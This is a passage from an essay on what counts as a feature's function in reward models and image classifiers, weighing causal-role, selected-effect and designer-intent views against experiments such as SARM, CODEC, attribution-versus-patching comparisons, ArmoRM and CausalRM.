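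A similar experiment on neurons had less success. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity correlated with length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or overlap with the question, and held those neurons at their median activation. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on pairs where the better answer had fewer exclamation marks rose from 71.13% to 72.16%. For length, it rose only from 77.93% to 78.02%. Accuracy fell from 75.63% to 74.91% on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, and it also fell in a smaller model. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the five interventions may have interfered with one another. Whatever the reason, a neuron's correlation with paragraph breaks was not a reliable sign that it caused the bias towards them.

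*BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods for editing reward models apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance. These methods can test a feature's suspected role but are much less useful for finding one that nobody has thought of.

### A score made of features

In an ordinary reward model, the split by SAE features is only approximate. It is exact in SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from SAE features. They kept only the first half of a language model and calculated the score from the features that the SAE found there:

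r = Σ z_i w_i.

Here z_i is the activation of feature i at the final token, and w_i is a weight learned from preference pairs. Deleting feature i's term from the sum changes the score by exactly z_i w_i, so attribution and ablation must agree at this step.

An engineer can also change the model's preferences by editing a weight. Zhang and colleagues found the feature that best distinguished preferred from rejected responses on safety prompts, and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while all other scores, including those of rejected responses to the same prompts, hardly changed. Much of this precision follows from the arithmetic, since a larger positive weight raises the score wherever the feature is active and has no effect elsewhere. Beyond that, the experiment shows that the feature is mostly inactive on other text, which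 is a fact about its response profile.

The design did not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared SARM with models from the 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Model | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, 4.3B parameters | 73.6 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Skywork, 8B | 71.8 | 94.2 |
| SARM trained with a token-level SAE | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| SARM with a random encoder | 68.4 | 88.9 |
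| SARM, 2.7B parameters | 64.2 | 87.3 |

The drop with a random encoder shows that the pretrained dictionary helped, not just the extra parameters. But the sum explains only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain why a feature fired, which depends on the half of the language model below it.

### Contributions in an image classifier

A classifier produces a number for each category, so researchers have to decide which number to explain. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) chose the number for the category the network ranked first. In their method, CODEC, a contribution depends on both what drives a neuron and what the neuron affects. CODEC borrows this distinction from neuroscience, where the two are called the neuron's receptive field and projective field.

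They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, using 50,000 images. Its units are channels, each of which responds to the same pattern at every position in the image. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel raised or lowered the top category's score. These contributions can be negative even though the activations cannot, so a very active channel may lower the top category's score, and its activation alone would not show this.

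The researchers then trained an SAE on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of channels that act together. For the category "black widow", they ablated the most important channels from the two groups most closely linked to it, 2% of the total. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while accuracy on other categories stayed about the same. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could classify black widows and nothing else. Across categories, they could destroy an ability by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than by activation.

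This is some of the best evidence for preferring causal roles to response profiles, because both methods were tested the same way in the same network. Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, but integrated gradients only estimate effects, and the evidence that the estimates are good comes mostly from the ablations. The main analysis also used only positive contributions, so it ignored channels that work by ruling categories out. Ablation was less effective in a vision transformer, which is closer in design to a reward model.

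### When attribution and patching disagree

Nadaf compared attribution with activation patching in two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Based on attribution, the score seemed to form near the end of the network. The last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of every 200 pairs. In Skywork, the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

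Nadaf then patched all 64 attention and MLP layers one at a time, copying each layer's activations from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred one. A full set of patches took about half an hour, and Nadaf tested one pair of responses each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they put the layers in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

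| Pair tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (p = 0.0002) | −0.282 (p = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (p = 0.042) | +0.125 (p = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (p = 0.598) | +0.075 (p = 0.556) |

The correlations average −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Four of the six are negative, and three of those have p-values below 0.05, although Nadaf's text gives these counts as three and two. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP ranked highest by attribution, with a contribution of 5.60, but patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP moved the score by 30.31.

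Nadaf's explanation is redundancy, meaning that parallel paths make up for changes to a late layer, but nothing downstream can recover from damage to an early one. This can't be right for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it to compensate. Changing what this MLP adds to the final state should change the score by a similar amount, apart from the effect of the final rescaling.

The way the library swaps activations may be a better explanation. The two responses usually differ in length, and the library copies activations only at positions that both have. If the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's final token, which is the only one the head reads, keeps its original activations. Patching the last MLP would then have no effect, but patching an early layer still would, because later attention layers carry information from the changed positions to the final token.

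The very large effect of the first MLP also needs explaining. Skywork's scores within helpfulness pairs differed by 6.4 on average, so a change of 30 is far more than we would expect from making a preferred response look like a rejected one. Copying early activations position by position mixes two unrelated sequences of words, which may produce activations well outside the network's normal range. We may learn little from the network's reaction to them about how it works on ordinary text. The library has a check that flags such cases, but Nadaf does not report using it on these pairs.

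The experiment shows that two standard methods, as people run them in practice, can point to different parts of the same network. It is weak evidence that attribution is misleading in general, and it did not test SAE features. Nadaf recommends using attribution to explore and patching to support causal claims. This is sensible if researchers also check the patches, perhaps in networks built so that their parts have known roles.

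### Spare parts and side effects

Even a well-run ablation can miss a feature's contribution. Suppose two features both detect links, and a later layer lowers the score by whichever activation is larger. If both are active at 1, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both raises the score by 1. Someone who ablated them only separately would conclude that neither had a job.

A feature can have a causal role even if ablating it has no effect, because other features may compensate for its loss. Cummins uses kidneys to make a similar point against earlier theories, which defined a part's function by what the body could not do without it. A person with two healthy kidneys doesn't need the left one, but its function is still to remove waste from the blood. On Cummins's own account, a part only has to contribute to what the system does. Ablating features in groups can help reveal such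 contributions, but even a shortlist of 300 features contains 44,850 pairs.

The opposite mistake is to count a side effect as a job. Nadaf's results may contain an example. Adding the "confidence" direction raised Skywork's score with a slope of 0.77, and adding the "hedging" direction raised it with a slope of 0.71. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, so it would be odd if the model rewarded both. The two directions may share another component, such as fluent writing, that explains both increases.

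A purely causal account has a deeper difficulty with side effects. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, and doctors can use the noise, but biologists don't say the heart is for thumping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives another example, a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to what the pipe can do, yet it seems strange to say the dirt is for controlling the flow.

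Cummins replies that a function is always relative to the ability we want to explain. The heart is a pump if we are explaining circulation, but could be a noise-maker if we were explaining the body's sounds. Cummins adds that the most worthwhile explanations show how simple parts, quite unlike the whole, combine in a complex way to produce a sophisticated ability. Explaining how multiplication and addition can rank essays would therefore be more worthwhile than explaining a noisy system by its noisy parts.

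This reply works, but researchers must then choose the ability before they can assign the job. If they want to explain why a reward model gives the scores it does, every feature that moves the score has a job, however small or accidental its effect. If they want to explain how the model predicts raters' choices, a feature has a job only if its effect helps with those predictions, and they would need to measure how ablation changes the model's accuracy as well as its scores. The link feature could pass that test and still lower the score for a link to a useful government website. Two researchers could therefore accept every ablation result and still disagree about what the feature is for, if one cares about agreement with raters and the other about the quality of answers.

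## The view that a feature's job is what training kept it for

Suppose an image classifier has a feature that fires on horses and also on a photograph of a cow in a dark field. The feature could be a horse detector that has made a mistake, or a detector of horses and poorly lit cows that is working correctly. Its response profile fits both descriptions, and so does its causal role, since it raises the "horse" output either way. Proponents of a third view try to choose between the descriptions by asking why training produced or kept the feature.

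### The disjunction problem

Philosophers ran into this difficulty when they tried to explain how a brain state can be about something. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1987 that this makes error impossible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Since the paper caused the "cat" state, the proposal implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to what the state represents.

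More careful measurement makes the problem worse. Suppose the horse feature fires on 1,000 images, of which 980 show horses and 20 show cows at night. The description "horse" fits 98% of these images, and "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. Anyone who picks the description that best matches the activations will choose the second, which treats all the feature's mistakes as part of its job.

Correlation also can't pick out one link in a causal chain as the thing represented. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on the retina, which all correlate with the same brain activity. Similarly, a reward model feature that correlates with a web address also correlates with the tokens that spell it and with the activations those tokens produce in the layer below.

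Fred Dretske held that a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given suitable background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as nothing else rings doorbells. If squirrels began ringing them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Because a representation can be false and indication in this sense can't, Dretske suggested that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things often fail to perform their functions, so a state could have the function of indicating horses and still occur in front of a cow.

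Interpretability researchers can mistake a feature that makes errors for one with several jobs. A feature that fires on horses, on cows at night and occasionally on garden sheds may mix unrelated concepts, or it may have a single job, such as detecting horses, that it does imperfectly. To tell which, researchers need an account of function that does more than list what the feature does.

### Why the heart is for pumping

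In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z if its presence results in Z and it is there *because* it results in Z. The second condition is too loose. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, but nobody would say the grip is for that. Wright later conceded the point and required that the result also be beneficial.

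Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tied function more closely to selection by defining a part's function as what earlier parts of the same type did that caused natural selection to favour them. This explains why the heart's function is to pump and not to thump, which the purely causal view had trouble explaining. Ancestral hearts did both, but only the pumping kept animals alive.

The theory also explains malfunction. A heart that can no longer pump is still for pumping, because its function depends on its history rather than its present condition.

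Functions can change as selection changes. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that selection favoured for flight, but they aren't for flying now. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore base functions on recent selection. Reward models need a rule like this because they start out as language models. A feature that responds to links may have developed because it helped to predict the characters after "https". If preference training then kept it because it lowered the scores of disliked answers, lowering those scores is its function in the reward model.

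### Selection within a lifetime

Evolution takes many generations, and a reward model has no ancestors in the usual sense. Garson and Papineau argue in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that selection can also happen inside a single brain. They wanted to explain how animals can represent things their ancestors never met, such as traffic lights.

Garson and Papineau's main example is a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons tends to respond to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that triggers feeding. The rat gets food when it eats something red but nothing when it tries something blue, so its brain keeps the connection from the red-responding neuron and eliminates the one from the blue-responding neuron. Garson and Papineau conclude that the surviving connection has the function of causing feeding,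 because that effect explains why it survived and the other didn't.

In this example the "red" neuron was there already, and selection acted on its connection to feeding. Preference training may work similarly if most of a reward model's features come from the original language model. Training would then select the feature's connection to the score, and the feature would have its new job only through that connection.

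Millikan's theory requires functional items to be copies of earlier ones, and synapses don't copy themselves. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops this requirement and holds that "differential retention is enough". Justine Kingsbury had already objected that this would give functions to rocks. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but being hard is not their function.

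Garson and Papineau reply that rocks don't compete. How quickly one rock erodes doesn't affect the others, whereas one synapse can survive at another's expense. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) builds this into the theory by defining a population as individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Several critics have attacked this condition. Garson and Papineau also reply that selection among rocks is a single round of sorting and doesn't build on earlier results. This reply is less convincing, because the dark wings of the peppered moth seem to be for camouflage, although selection only made an existing colour more common. Garson and Papineau notice this difficulty themselves.

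Garson and Papineau's discussion of addiction is perhaps more useful for thinking about reward models. Normally the brain releases dopamine after an unexpected reward, and this strengthens the connections that led to it. Alcohol, nicotine and other drugs release dopamine whether or not anything good has happened. Garson and Papineau say that the resulting habits have the function of obtaining the drug, even though reinforcement did not evolve for that purpose. On this view, a habit's function depends on what actually strengthened the connections. Likewise, the function of a reward model's features depends on the labels raters actually gave, including the mistaken ones.

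### What gradient descent keeps

Gradient descent trains a network by lowering its loss in many small steps. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares this to natural selection. The random starting weights supply variation, and training amplifies the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies a similar idea to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, so training tends to preserve the weights through which that pattern causes the output "panda".

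For a reward model the process is easy to follow in a simple case. Let f be the activation of a link feature, 1 if a response contains a link and 0 if it doesn't, and let *a* be the weight with which the feature enters the score. Differentiating the loss for a preference pair shows that the pair changes *a* in proportion to

(1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)) × (f_chosen − f_rejected).

If both responses contain links, or neither does, the second factor is zero, so the pair has no effect on *a*. A pair raises *a* if only the chosen response contains a link and lowers it if only the rejected one does.

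In Riggs and Brinkmann's data, 940 pairs have a link only in the rejected response, and 199 have one only in the chosen response. If a model trains on these pairs, the responses otherwise score the same, and *a* starts at zero, then the first factor is initially 0.5 for every pair. The 940 pairs contribute −470 and the 199 contribute +99.5, so *a* falls. As it falls, the contribution from the 940 pairs shrinks and the contribution from the 199 grows, until they balance at *a* = −ln(940/199) ≈ −1.55. A link then lowers a response's score by about a point and a half.

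| Pairs | Number | Loss per pair at the start | Loss per pair at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link only in the rejected response | 940 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Link only in the chosen response | 199 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
| All of these pairs | 1,139 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

The feature lowered the loss on the 940 pairs by reducing the scores of responses that raters had rejected, and this is its selected effect. It also reduced the scores of responses with links in the other 199 pairs, but there it raised the loss, so those cases can't explain why the feature has a negative weight. The feature is therefore failing at its job when it lowers the score of a response with a useful link to a government website, even though it is behaving exactly as it did throughout training.

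Training also affects what the feature responds to. Once *a* is negative, each of the 199 pairs pushes the feature to fire less on the chosen response, and each of the 940 pushes it to fire more on the rejected one. If the network can learn a cue that separates good links from bad ones, such as a ".gov" ending, these pressures will gradually stop the feature from firing on the good ones. Otherwise, the pressures cancel out and the feature keeps firing on good links.

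The same reasoning applies to the horse feature. If the training images included some correctly labelled cows at night, firing on them raised the loss. Training kept the feature because it fired on horses, so it is a horse detector that makes mistakes. If firing on cows at night had helped the classifier predict their labels, detecting them would be part of the feature's job.

### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

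Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent calculates which way each weight should move. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss this difference for language models and conclude that it doesn't matter. They argue that natural selection and gradient descent are both optimisation processes that set a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. This seems right about function. Wright's condition requires only that a thing be there because of what it does, and the weight of −1.55 is there because of what it does to the loss.

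Garson's requirement of a competing population is harder to meet, because training changes one network rather than choosing among many. But unlike rocks on a beach, the features inside the network affect one another's chances of being kept. The factor 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the same for every feature active on a pair. On the 940 pairs, the link feature alone reduces it from 0.5 to 0.17. A second feature that fires on sales language in the same rejected responses would then get only about a third of the gradient it would have had on its own.

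Many training set-ups also shrink every weight slightly at each step. A weight that no longer helps lower the loss therefore fades, and most of the weights that stay large are ones that still help. Similarly, natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations long after a trait has become universal.

*Models Don't Get Reward* includes the caveat that gradient descent tends to settle in broad regions of fairly low loss and may miss narrow regions where the loss is even lower. A feature could therefore survive partly because it was easy to reach or because it tolerates small changes in other weights, and neither property is much like a job. To identify a selected effect, researchers need evidence that the effect lowered the loss and that lowering the loss helped to keep the feature.

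### Objections from interpretability

People who study neural networks have raised several doubts about this view. One is that a mistake may just be a bad prediction, which we can recognise without knowing the feature's history. If a system takes an animal in the dark for a horse and expects brown fur, but a torch reveals black and white patches, the system was wrong. If it expected either coat with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" accurately described the feature all along. This approach works equally well for telling stars from comets, where selection may have played no part. It also directs researchers to what the rest of the network does with the feature, which is useful to study on any view of what features are for.

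But a prediction can only be bad relative to something it was supposed to match. For a reward model this is the rater's choice, which is also the target in the loss, so the same outputs will usually count as wrong on both accounts, though the part at fault may differ. When a classifier calls a cow a horse, the horse feature may have misfired. Or the feature may have been for detecting large four-legged animals, and a later layer gave it too much weight. The prediction is the same either way, so to say which part failed, we need to know what each was supposed to contribute.

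Another objection is that training may not shape individual components at all. A network could recognise objects perfectly with a component that fires on horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, provided it had enough such components in the right arrangement. Gradient descent does adjust each weight individually, but the size of the adjustment depends on what the other features are doing. In a network like this, it is probably best to say that the group has a job and each component only contributes to it. Garson and Papineau allow for this in the brain, where selection can strengthen one group of synapses over another and so give the whole group a function. How often researchers will have to assign jobs to groups instead of single components depends on how many features have one main job, which is still in dispute.

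Some have also suggested that *future* selection would fit our judgements better than past selection. Suppose none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Then nothing selected against mistaking a cow for a horse in the dark, and it is hard to see how history could make this a mistake. If a friend now points out the horns and we stop confusing the two, this later correction shows that something was wrong.

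A defender of past selection can reply that firing on cows at night never helped to keep the detector either, so it isn't part of the detector's job. Defining a feature's function by future training also has odd consequences. If two companies download the same reward model and later train it on different data, one feature would have two different functions before either company started. If nobody ever trains the model again, its features would have no functions. The suggestion still points to a useful measurement, which is how training on a newly labeled example would change the feature. An engineer can calculate this without making the change. The result shows what the new label would correct, but it doesn't explain why the feature is there.

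Many researchers would say that they don't need to know what training kept a feature for, because interpretability is about what a network's parts do. If they can predict when a feature will fire on the wrong things and what will happen next, they know enough to debug the model or check that it is safe. A label such as "horse detector" is then only a convenient summary.

A feature's training history is largely unnecessary for predicting what a fixed network will do. It becomes useful when someone plans to change the network. Garson argues in *How to be a function pluralist* that several concepts of function belong within a single discipline, and interpretability could use both causal roles and selected effects. Suppose two link features lower the score by the same amount on every response an engineer has tested. One persists because raters disliked spam, and the other is left over from pretraining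 and has never mattered to the loss. Their causal roles match, but adding training pairs with useful links is likely to affect them differently, because other training examples support the first and none support the second.

### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined in 1987 that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an atom-for-atom duplicate of Davidson. Swampman walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends. But it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on the selected-effects view its heart isn't for pumping and its thoughts aren't about anything. Many people find this very hard to accept.

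The equivalent for AI would be a random number generator that happened to produce the exact weights of a trained reward model. The two networks would give every response the same score, and ablating the link feature would have the same effect in both. Only the trained network's feature would have a job. (A downloaded copy of a trained model is a different matter, because its weights are what they are as a result of the original's training.)

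Dretske replied by imagining a freak storm in a junkyard that assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the fuel. The gauge isn't broken, because nobody designed it to measure anything, though we may be inclined to say it is. Dretske thought we should revise our intuitions about Swampman in the same way.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, compares representation with water. People recognised water by its look and taste before chemists found that it is H₂O. A liquid with the same look and taste but a different composition wouldn't be water, and similarly Swampman, who lacks our history, wouldn't really represent anything. Peter Schulte has objected that being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas Swampman behaves just like us without that history. Papineau replies that history explains why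 representing systems form a single natural kind, but grants that it may add little to our understanding of how representation works today. That is a large concession if the goal is to understand a present-day network.

Nicholas Shea's theory relies less on the distant past. As Landau and Keren summarise it, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled representations at first, but thinks it can acquire them by interacting with its surroundings, learning from feedback and settling into stable patterns of success and failure. On this theory, the accidental reward model could acquire functions once someone began training it on labelled pairs. Shea also allows design to be a source of functions, which makes his theory more flexible than classical versions. But if nobody trains a reward model further, its functions would still depend on its past.

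Other philosophers have tried to define function without history. Bence Nanay says that a trait's function is whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that such theories face a dilemma. If function depends on what would happen in the organism's actual circumstances, its mental states lose their content whenever conditions are bad. If it depends on what would happen under standard conditions, something must determine which conditions are standard, and the most plausible candidates are design and past selection. The same difficulty would arise for a theory on which the link feature is for whatever would lower the loss under normal conditions, because "normal" most obviously means "like the training data", so the theory would still depend on the feature's training history.

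Swampman may not be much of a problem for reward models, because nobody will ever get a working reward model by chance. Random networks do exist, though, and the theory sensibly implies that the describable features Heap and colleagues found in untrained language models aren't for anything, because no training kept them. A more practical difficulty is that someone who downloads a reward model without its training data may be able to work out every feature's causal role and still have to guess at the selected effects.

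### When two properties always occur together

Even a complete training history may not settle what a feature's job is. Fodor gave the example of a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that in the frog's natural habitat all flies, and only flies, were small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then have been just as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it is unclear which the frog's detector is for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts theories of this kind to AI, discusses the same objection.

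The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping always went together too, but only the pumping helped. This explanation is enough for hearts but not for the frog, because both of the prey's properties helped. The frog caught its prey by detecting something small and dark, and it survived because the prey was food. Millikan concludes that the frog's signal represents food, since the frog's feeding system succeeds only if food is there. Neander concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't detect nutrients and so selection can't have favoured it for detecting them.

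Neander's and Millikan's accounts can also disagree about the link feature, even though both start from the same training history. On Neander's account, the feature is for detecting links, because it is sensitive to links. It therefore did its own part correctly when it fired on the government website, and the fault lies in treating links as a bad sign. On Millikan's account, the feature is for picking out the kind of answer that raters reject, because its effect on the score lowers the loss only when the answer is of that kind. It therefore misfired on the government website.

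The difficulty is greater when a feature is sensitive to two properties that nothing in the data separates. Suppose a feature responds to links and to sales language, and every response in training had both or neither. Each pair then pushed the feature's sensitivity to both properties in the same direction for the same reason. If the feature later fires on a link in a plain, helpful answer, we can't tell from the training history whether this is a mistake. In the worked example, only the 199 pairs in which the chosen response had a link counted against penalising useful links. Without them, *a* would have kept falling, and nothing in training would have separated "contains a link" from "raters reject it".

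Philosophers have reached no consensus about such cases. Bergman suggests accepting that some representations are indeterminate, much as "tall" has no exact boundary, and argues that this would not be catastrophic for the theory. The suggestion suits reward models quite well, because the indeterminacy has a known source and engineers can reduce it. They can add pairs in which links appear without sales language, or sales language without links, and further training will then favour one sensitivity over the other. This gives the feature a more definite job from then on, but it doesn't settle what the job was before. To call the earlier penalty on a useful link a mistake, the engineers would still have to appeal to what they wanted the model to do.

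## The view that the makers' purpose sets a feature's job

A new kettle that leaks is faulty because its makers wanted it to hold water. On a fourth view of function, we should judge the parts of reward models and classifiers the same way, because these models are also artefacts, things people make for a purpose. The company that trained the reward model wanted better answers to get higher scores, so on this view a link feature that lowers an answer's score for linking to the right government website is doing its job badly, whatever labels it learned from.

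Engineers seem to assume something like this view when they call a feature "spurious" or a "shortcut". The view also gives them a standard that doesn't depend on what the feature responds to, what it does to the score or how it arose, so a feature can be at fault even if it fits the training labels perfectly.

### What makes an artefact for something

On the simplest account, which Karen Neander defended in 1991, a person gives an object a function by choosing it for an effect. Unlike a heart, the object needs no history to have its function. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the heel of a shoe is for hammering as soon as someone pounds in a nail with it. An artefact can even be for something it could never do. Fertility talismans don't work, but it is natural to say that they are for ensuring fertility, because people make them for that purpose.

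Philosophers disagree about whose intentions count. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that some theories appeal to designers and others to users. The choice between them could easily change what a reward model's feature is for. Suppose one company trains the model to rank chatbot answers, and another downloads it to pick out short, plain texts. A feature that penalises headings might be a nuisance to the first company and useful to the second.

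Others reject the appeal to makers' intentions altogether. In *Artifacts and Their Functions*, Eaton calls intention-based accounts of function fatally flawed and prefers one based on a history of selection, like the account Ruth Millikan proposed for living things. Beth Preston argues that intentions spread along with the objects, since people intend to make plates only in cultures that already have plates. If Eaton and Preston are right, the makers' purpose is at most one part of the history that gives an artefact its function.

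Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because nobody designed their individual features. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses the bent metal strip in a thermostat, which has the function of measuring temperature because somebody put it there to do that. The makers of the reward model chose its data, loss and architecture, but they didn't put the link feature there and may never find out that it exists. The philosopher Steven Vogel points out that all builders rely on processes they didn't design and don't fully understand. These processes are mostly the behavior of metals in a thermostat, but in a reward model they include nearly everything that happens between the text and the score.

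### Inheriting a job from the whole

The usual reply is that a feature can inherit a job from the process that produces it. Millikan's example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. Natural selection can't have favoured that shade, but it did favour the mechanism that matches the skin to the surroundings, so the new shade is for camouflage. Similarly, engineers run a training procedure to get a network that can tell good answers from bad ones, so the features it produces are for helping with that task, even if no engineer thought of them.

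*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion starting from the finished network. It treats deep networks as mechanisms with purposes, and argues that we can assess whether a network fulfils its purpose only by breaking it into components and finding out what each contributes.

Inheritance explains how a feature nobody designed can malfunction. If the chameleon turns the wrong brown, the colour is still for camouflage but fails to provide it. Likewise, the link feature can fail at its job of helping to judge answers.

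The problem with this view is that it gives every feature in the network the same job. A feature that fires on apologies and one that fires on computer code would both be for helping to judge answers. To say anything more specific, we have to add what each feature responds to or what it does to the score. Similarly, engineers can often work out what a component does from a machine's structure, but they need to know people's goals to say what the whole machine is for.

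### Sorting features into intended and spurious

Researchers usually begin with a property that they don't want the model to reward, and then look for features that respond to it. Sun et al. and Shinoda et al. both did this when they tried to remove biases such as a preference for formatted text. Their experiments could show that a feature affected the score, but the researchers themselves decided that it shouldn't.

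That decision is often harder than it looks. Headings make a long set of instructions easier to follow but a two-line answer harder to read. A feature that rewards headings may therefore be wanted for some prompts and unwanted for others, so labeling it "spurious" would be only partly right.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, tried to avoid the problem by building the purposes into the model. Their reward model, ArmoRM, starts from an existing reward model with its weights frozen. It produces 19 scores instead of one, with names such as helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and code readability. Each score comes from its own weight vector, trained to predict ratings from people or language models on a scale from 0 to 1.

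A second, smaller network uses the prompt to set a weight for each of the 19 scores, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a mathematics problem. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. An engineer who finds that length accounts for 60% of an overall score and helpfulness for 40% can correct the bias.

Wang and colleagues found one such bias in their own model, because most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. They corrected each score r_i by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

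r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbose.

Each λ_i was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose a long answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity, while a short one scores 0.7 and 0.3. If λ_i is 0.3, subtracting 0.3 times the verbosity score gives corrected helpfulness scores of 0.53 for the long answer and 0.61 for the short one, so the short answer now scores higher.

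ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. Part of the gain may come from the extra rating data rather than from the named objectives. The names make the model easier to adjust, but they describe what the raters had to judge, and a score named "honesty" can partly track length. Wang and colleagues kept two separate helpfulness scores because one set of ratings came from human annotators and the other from GPT-4, with different instructions. The names apply only to the outputs. Nobody designed the features underneath, and one feature can contribute to all 19 scores.

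The design also complicates analysis. Nadaf's library needs a single reward direction, so by default it averages ArmoRM's 19. This average does not vary with the prompt, and it counts verbosity in an answer's favour, although ArmoRM subtracts it. Nadaf's measurements of ArmoRM may therefore describe this average better than they describe ArmoRM's actual score.

### Separating the relevant from the irrelevant

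Engineers can correct for verbosity only because they know about it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a reward model meant to ignore irrelevant properties without anyone having to list them. CausalRM converts the network's final state into two shorter lists of numbers, a "causal" list of 128 and a "non-causal" list of 512, and calculates the reward from the causal list alone.

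Several training objectives are meant to put the right information in each list. An extra output is trained to predict the rater's choice from the non-causal list, while the network beneath it is trained to make that prediction fail. Another component is trained to reconstruct the original state from both lists together, which penalizes the network for discarding information. Two penalties limit how much information each list can hold.

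Nothing in this process identifies which properties the network's makers consider irrelevant. If raters tend to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so the training objective favours keeping length on the list of causal factors. Yang and colleagues prove that the relevant factors can be recovered, but their proof assumes data from several environments that differ only in irrelevant properties, and their training procedure doesn't compare such environments.

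CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. In one, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test pairs, each response had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase. A standard reward model's accuracy fell to 59.2%, from 70.6% when it was trained and tested on clean data, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3% to 70.6%. CausalRM's small drop is surprising because the phrase predicted the training labels very well. If the researchers added it independently to each response, a model could have matched about 80% of the labels by choosing the response with the phrase and guessing when both responses or neither had it. The result is good evidence for the method, but the theory doesn't fully explain it.

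CausalRM's scores for mathematical solutions also varied little with length. A model that ignored its entire input would show the same result, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether CausalRM responded to something that should matter, the final answer. They replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one, leaving the working unchanged, and put the correct answer at the end of wrong solutions. They used 100 preference pairs in each direction from each of seven datasets, and compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two earlier methods, GoalRM and InfoRM.

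| Reward model | Score fell (right answer made wrong) | Score rose (wrong answer made right) | Average changes in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 86.1% | 86.6% | −0.76 and +0.77 |
| GoalRM | 70.1% | 70.9% | −0.62 and +0.63 |
| Standard | 65.0% | 63.7% | −0.48 and +0.51 |
| InfoRM | 29.1% | 27.6% | −0.25 and +0.26 |

The percentages are easier to compare than the average changes because reward models can use different scales. CausalRM's score moved in the expected direction in about 86% of cases, far more often than the others' did.

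Testing both directions was a good idea because it showed that CausalRM does more than check whether the final answer agrees with the working. A model that only checked for agreement would lower the score when a wrong answer was pasted into a correct solution. It would often also lower the score when a correct answer was pasted into a faulty solution, because that answer usually contradicts the working. CausalRM's scores mostly rose in the second case.

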